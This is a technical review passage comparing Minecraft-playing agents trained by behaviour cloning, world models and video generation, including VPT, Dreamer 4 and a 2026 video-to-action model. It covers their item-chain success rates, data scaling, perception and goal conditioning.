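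1. pay people to play for about 2,000 hours while a program records their keypresses and mouse movements;
2. train an inverse dynamics model, a network that works out the action at each moment from the frames before and after it;
3. run that network on online videos and clone the actions it infers.

The second step is much easier than cloning, because the network's input includes the result of the action. If the view swings left in the next frame, the player moved the mouse left, whatever the player was planning. OpenAI's network predicted 90.6 per cent of keypresses correctly on recordings it had not trained on. The team found about 270,000 hours of video and kept the 70,000 that showed ordinary survival play without logos or face cameras. Those 70,000 hours are more than 80 times the size of the MineRL dataset. The team cloned a policy with half a billion weights from these videos.

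The agent had no crafting commands, so it opened the crafting screen and dragged items into the right slots with the mouse, as a human player does. It also had to read its inventory from the image. Starting with an empty inventory, a skilled player typically needs about 970 actions to make a crafting table this way and 2,790 to make stone tools.

| Training | How far the agent got |
|---|---|
| Cloning online video | Crafting table, rarely |
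| Cloning online video, then early-game video | Crafting table, 2.5 times as many |
| Cloning online video, then house-building recordings | Stone tools |
| Cloning online video, then reinforcement learning | Iron ore and furnace |
| Cloning online video, then early-game video, then reinforcement learning | Iron pickaxe in over 80% of episodes, diamond in almost 20% |

OpenAI used keywords such as "let's play episode 1" to select the early-game videos from the original 70,000 hours. After training on them again, the agent obtained more of the same items but no new ones. For the house-building recordings, OpenAI paid players to build a simple house within 10 minutes of starting a new game. After training on these recordings, the agent made wooden tools, mined cobblestone and made stone tools.

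Baker and colleagues' crafting rate for the first clone is probably too high. They report that it made 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for paid players, and that the house-building recordings multiplied its rate by 213, which would be 40 tables an hour. When Hafner and colleagues later tested the first clone, it made a table in only 1.7 per cent of 1,000 hour-long episodes, which suggests an average nearer 0.02 an hour.

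With reinforcement learning, the agent reached diamonds, but training used about 14 billion frames of play, or 1,750 times MineRL's limit. The clone was essential, because an agent that started from random weights never learned to collect logs reliably. The agent also needed a penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy of the clone. Without that penalty, it got no further than sticks and crafting tables. In preliminary runs, reinforcement learning worked better from the early-game clone than from the clone that had made stone tools.

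OpenAI also varied the amount of video. After further cloning on the house-building recordings, only the agent trained on the full 70,000 hours made stone tools. That agent also had a network seven times as large as the others, so the test can't show whether it got further because of the extra video or the larger network.

### Clones compared on the same recordings

OpenAI released its paid players' recordings. Hafner and colleagues used 2,541 hours of them to train Dreamer 4 and several cloned agents for comparison. All the agents used the full mouse interface and played 1,000 one-hour episodes.

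The clones differed in what their networks had learned beforehand. One started from scratch, and another started from Gemma 3, a model that Google had trained on images and text. A third started from Dreamer 4's world model, which had learned to predict the next frames of the recordings. Some clones also received a goal with each image, such as "mine iron ore". The table gives the percentage of episodes in which each agent obtained each item, except the diamond, which only Dreamer 4 found.

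| Item | VPT, early-game | Scratch | Scratch, with goals | Gemma 3, with goals | World model | World model, with goals | Dreamer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 84.3 | 71.4 | 97.3 | 98.5 | 92.6 | 99.6 | 99.1 |
| Crafting table | 4.7 | 63.8 | 93.5 | 97.2 | 90.6 | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| Wooden pickaxe | 0.0 | 33.8 | 86.5 | 94.1 | 77.3 | 97.3 | 96.6 |
| Cobblestone | 6.9 | 32.0 | 83.9 | 91.6 | 77.4 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
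| Stone pickaxe | 0.0 | 8.8 | 53.8 | 76.7 | 38.4 | 89.4 | 90.1 |
| Iron ore | 0.1 | 3.6 | 26.5 | 46.3 | 22.0 | 62.9 | 66.7 |
| Furnace | 0.0 | 4.0 | 16.2 | 42.4 | 28.0 | 51.1 | 58.1 |
| Iron ingot | 0.1 | 0.2 | 4.3 | 22.5 | 1.2 | 27.8 | 39.5 |
| Iron pickaxe | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 11.2 | 0.1 | 16.9 | 29.0 |

The first column understates what VPT's method can do because it leaves out the house-building clone. Hafner and colleagues also write that Dreamer 4 used a hundredth of VPT's data, but they count all 270,000 hours that OpenAI found. The VPT clone trained on 70,000 hours, so the ratio is closer to 1 in 28.

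### Where the best clones stop now

The world-model clone with goals got furthest of the agents that clone actions directly. It made an iron pickaxe in 169 of its 1,000 episodes, compared with about 1 per cent for Amiranashvili and colleagues' agent, but it never found a diamond. Most of its episodes failed late in the chain. It made an ingot in 44 per cent of the episodes in which it mined iron ore, and an iron pickaxe in 61 per cent of those in which it made an ingot. Dreamer 4 found 7 diamonds in the 290 episodes in which it made an iron pickaxe. If the clone had been equally good at that last step, there would have been only about a 4 per cent chance that Dreamer 4 would find all seven diamonds.

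An agent that imitates less directly has since found diamonds. *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (Ryu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) splits the agent's policy into two networks. The first, a video generator with 14 billion weights, takes the last few seconds of play and generates the next 1.6 seconds as a good player might have played them. The second infers which actions would produce those frames, much like VPT's inverse dynamics model. The generator then starts again from what happened in the game, so it can plan around a mistake.

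The team trained one version on about 3,000 hours of human recordings alone, with no rewards and no practice in the game. It obtained a diamond in seven of 128 episodes, or 5.5 per cent. With so few successes, the true rate could be from about 2 to 11 per cent, but even the low end is above Dreamer 4's 0.7 per cent. Hand-written rules selected the generator's next target item based on the agent's inventory, which MineRL's research track would have banned.

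These agents also had an hour per episode and came back to life after dying, neither of which MineRL allowed. Ryu and colleagues measured the effect of such rules on another version of their agent, which learned its actions by practice. When they cut its episodes at 30 minutes or the first death, to match the rules used for DreamerV3, its stone-pickaxe rate fell from 72.7 to 53.1 per cent and its iron-pickaxe rate from 15.6 to 8.6 per cent. When Hafner and colleagues' best clone made an iron pickaxe, it took 17 minutes on average, so under MineRL's 15-minute limit many of those runs would have ended at stone tools or iron ore.

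Most other recent work on vision-language agents, which understand both images and text, tests separate tasks rather than the item chain. Some of these agents still find menus difficult: *3A-VLA* (2026) reports success in about 35 per cent of menu tasks, and *GROW* (2026) needed reinforcement learning to raise the best success rate on its own set of tasks from 39.1 to 68.4 per cent. Other kinds of AI have gone well beyond diamonds. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (2026) describes agents that finished the game by writing programs to play it.

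### More examples of rare actions

Larger datasets may have helped agents progress since MineRL because they contain more examples of crafting, placing and smelting, though VPT's results suggest that extra hours help mainly when they contain the actions the agent is missing. VPT's first clone learned from 70,000 hours of mixed play and seldom made a crafting table. Hafner and colleagues trained a clone from scratch, without goals, on less than a twentieth as many hours, and it made a wooden pickaxe in a third of its episodes. Its training data included only stretches in which a player completes one of 20 listed tasks. It also had sharper images and recorded rather than inferred player actions, so the choice of footage may not explain the whole difference.

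Ryu and colleagues counted the hours of footage in their recordings for each step of the chain. Cobblestone has 153 hours, logs 126, iron ore 68 and diamonds 9.5, while each crafting, placing or smelting step has between 2.7 and 12.3. To even this out, the team sampled training clips for each step in proportion to the fourth root of its hours. Cobblestone has 57 times as much footage as the scarcest step but is sampled only 2.7 times as often. UEFDRL tried giving rare actions more weight in the loss, without success. Repeating whole clips is gentler, because each clip also includes moments before the player starts crafting.

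Even the scarcest step has about 190,000 frames, while the command for a wooden pickaxe fills at most about 380 frames in MineRL's diamond recordings. Part of the gap comes from the interface, since MineRL's format reduces a craft to a single command and the full interface keeps all the cursor movements. Using the mouse makes crafting harder, but it also makes crafting a much larger part of the training data.

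More play of every kind brings slower gains. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Behavior Cloning Improves Causal Reasoning*, cloned players of many 3D games with networks of up to 1.2 billion weights. For the largest network, the loss on unseen play followed

$$L(D) = 1.111 + \left(\frac{17}{D}\right)^{0.234},$$

where $D$ is the number of training frames. Doubling the data removes about 15 per cent of the part above 1.111, and halving that part takes 19 times as much data. The formula describes an average over all frames, so it can't show when a network will learn an action that fills one frame in 10,000.

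### Better perception

A network may also play better because it represents the image better. Hafner and colleagues' three clones that are given goals are the best test of this, since all three learned their actions from the same selected recordings. The clone trained from scratch made a stone pickaxe in 53.8 per cent of episodes, the one based on Gemma 3 in 76.7 per cent and the one based on the world model in 89.4 per cent. For the iron pickaxe, the rates were 0.6, 11.2 and 16.9 per cent, in the same order. So learning to predict Minecraft video helped more than Gemma 3's much broader training.

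These clones differ in more than perception. To predict the next frame, a network has to learn what actions do, for example that a block disappears after enough blows. The world model was also trained on all 2,541 hours of footage, some of which the clone from scratch never received, so some of the world model's advantage may come from the extra examples.

Small details matter in the full interface. Ryu and colleagues found that the image compressor in their video generator blurred the cursor and changed the digits in the small item counts, so they doubled the size of the cursor and tripled that of the item bar. They don't report how the agent would have done without these changes, but an agent that misreads 2 logs as 3 will start crafting too soon.

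Larger networks also seem to make better use of the image. In *Pixels to Play*, Yue, Green and colleagues (2025) found that their clone played badly until they hid its past actions from it. Yue, Salia and colleagues (2026) put the actions back and tested how much the network relied on the image. They swapped frames for others from the same game and recorded how far the network's predictions changed. The predictions changed more with larger networks and, except with very little data, with more training data. This may be why UEFDRL did better without past frames while later agents benefit from several seconds of them, though nobody has tested that on the diamond task.

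### Goals that identify the stage

Hafner and colleagues trained two of their clones, one from scratch and one based on the world model, both with and without goals. Goals raised the stone-pickaxe rate by 45 percentage points for the clone from scratch and by 51 for the one based on the world model. Starting from the world model raised it less, by 30 points without goals and 36 with them. The iron-pickaxe rate rose from 0.0 per cent without goals to 0.6 with them for the clone from scratch, and from 0.1 to 16.9 for the one based on the world model.

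Giving an agent a goal makes a rare action common within its stage, as the reward input did for WinOrGoHome's agent. Yue, Salia and colleagues saw a similar effect in the shooting game Quake, in a maze where the player has to press three red buttons to open a door. Without instructions, the clones often missed a button, since walking past one looks almost the same as ordinary play. Adding the text "press the red button" greatly raised the success rate at every network size, and even a network with 1.2 billion weights still needed it. The team ran only five trials for each condition.

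The goals also supplied some planning. In Hafner and colleagues' fixed list, the agent has to collect 10 logs before it makes anything, then make new planks and a new table each time it needs a table. An agent that follows the list won't end up underground without wood, which was a common failure of Amiranashvili and colleagues' clone. The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from knowing the stage and how much from carrying enough wood.

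An agent may also fail to stick to a goal it has been given. Ryu and colleagues' video generator often moved on to the next item after repeatedly failing at the current one. They fixed this by having it predict the next frames with and without the goal, then exaggerate the difference between the two predictions. They report that the agent still could not have handled the hour-long task without a separate component to choose its goals.

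Instructions can also help agents that don't learn from human recordings. In *Decoupling Planning and Control for Instructable Agents*, Tang, Allen and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a controller on seven tasks, including MineRL's diamond task. The controller did better when a vision-language model sent it written instructions.

A cloned agent still needs something to decide when to move from one goal to the next. Ryu and colleagues wrote rules for this, and they note that Hafner and colleagues don't explain how their agents advance through the list. Some steps on the list, such as using a pickaxe, can't be detected from the inventory. JueWu-MC's scheduler learned to recognise the stage from the inventory alone, so replacing the rules with a learned scheduler looks feasible, but neither team tested one.
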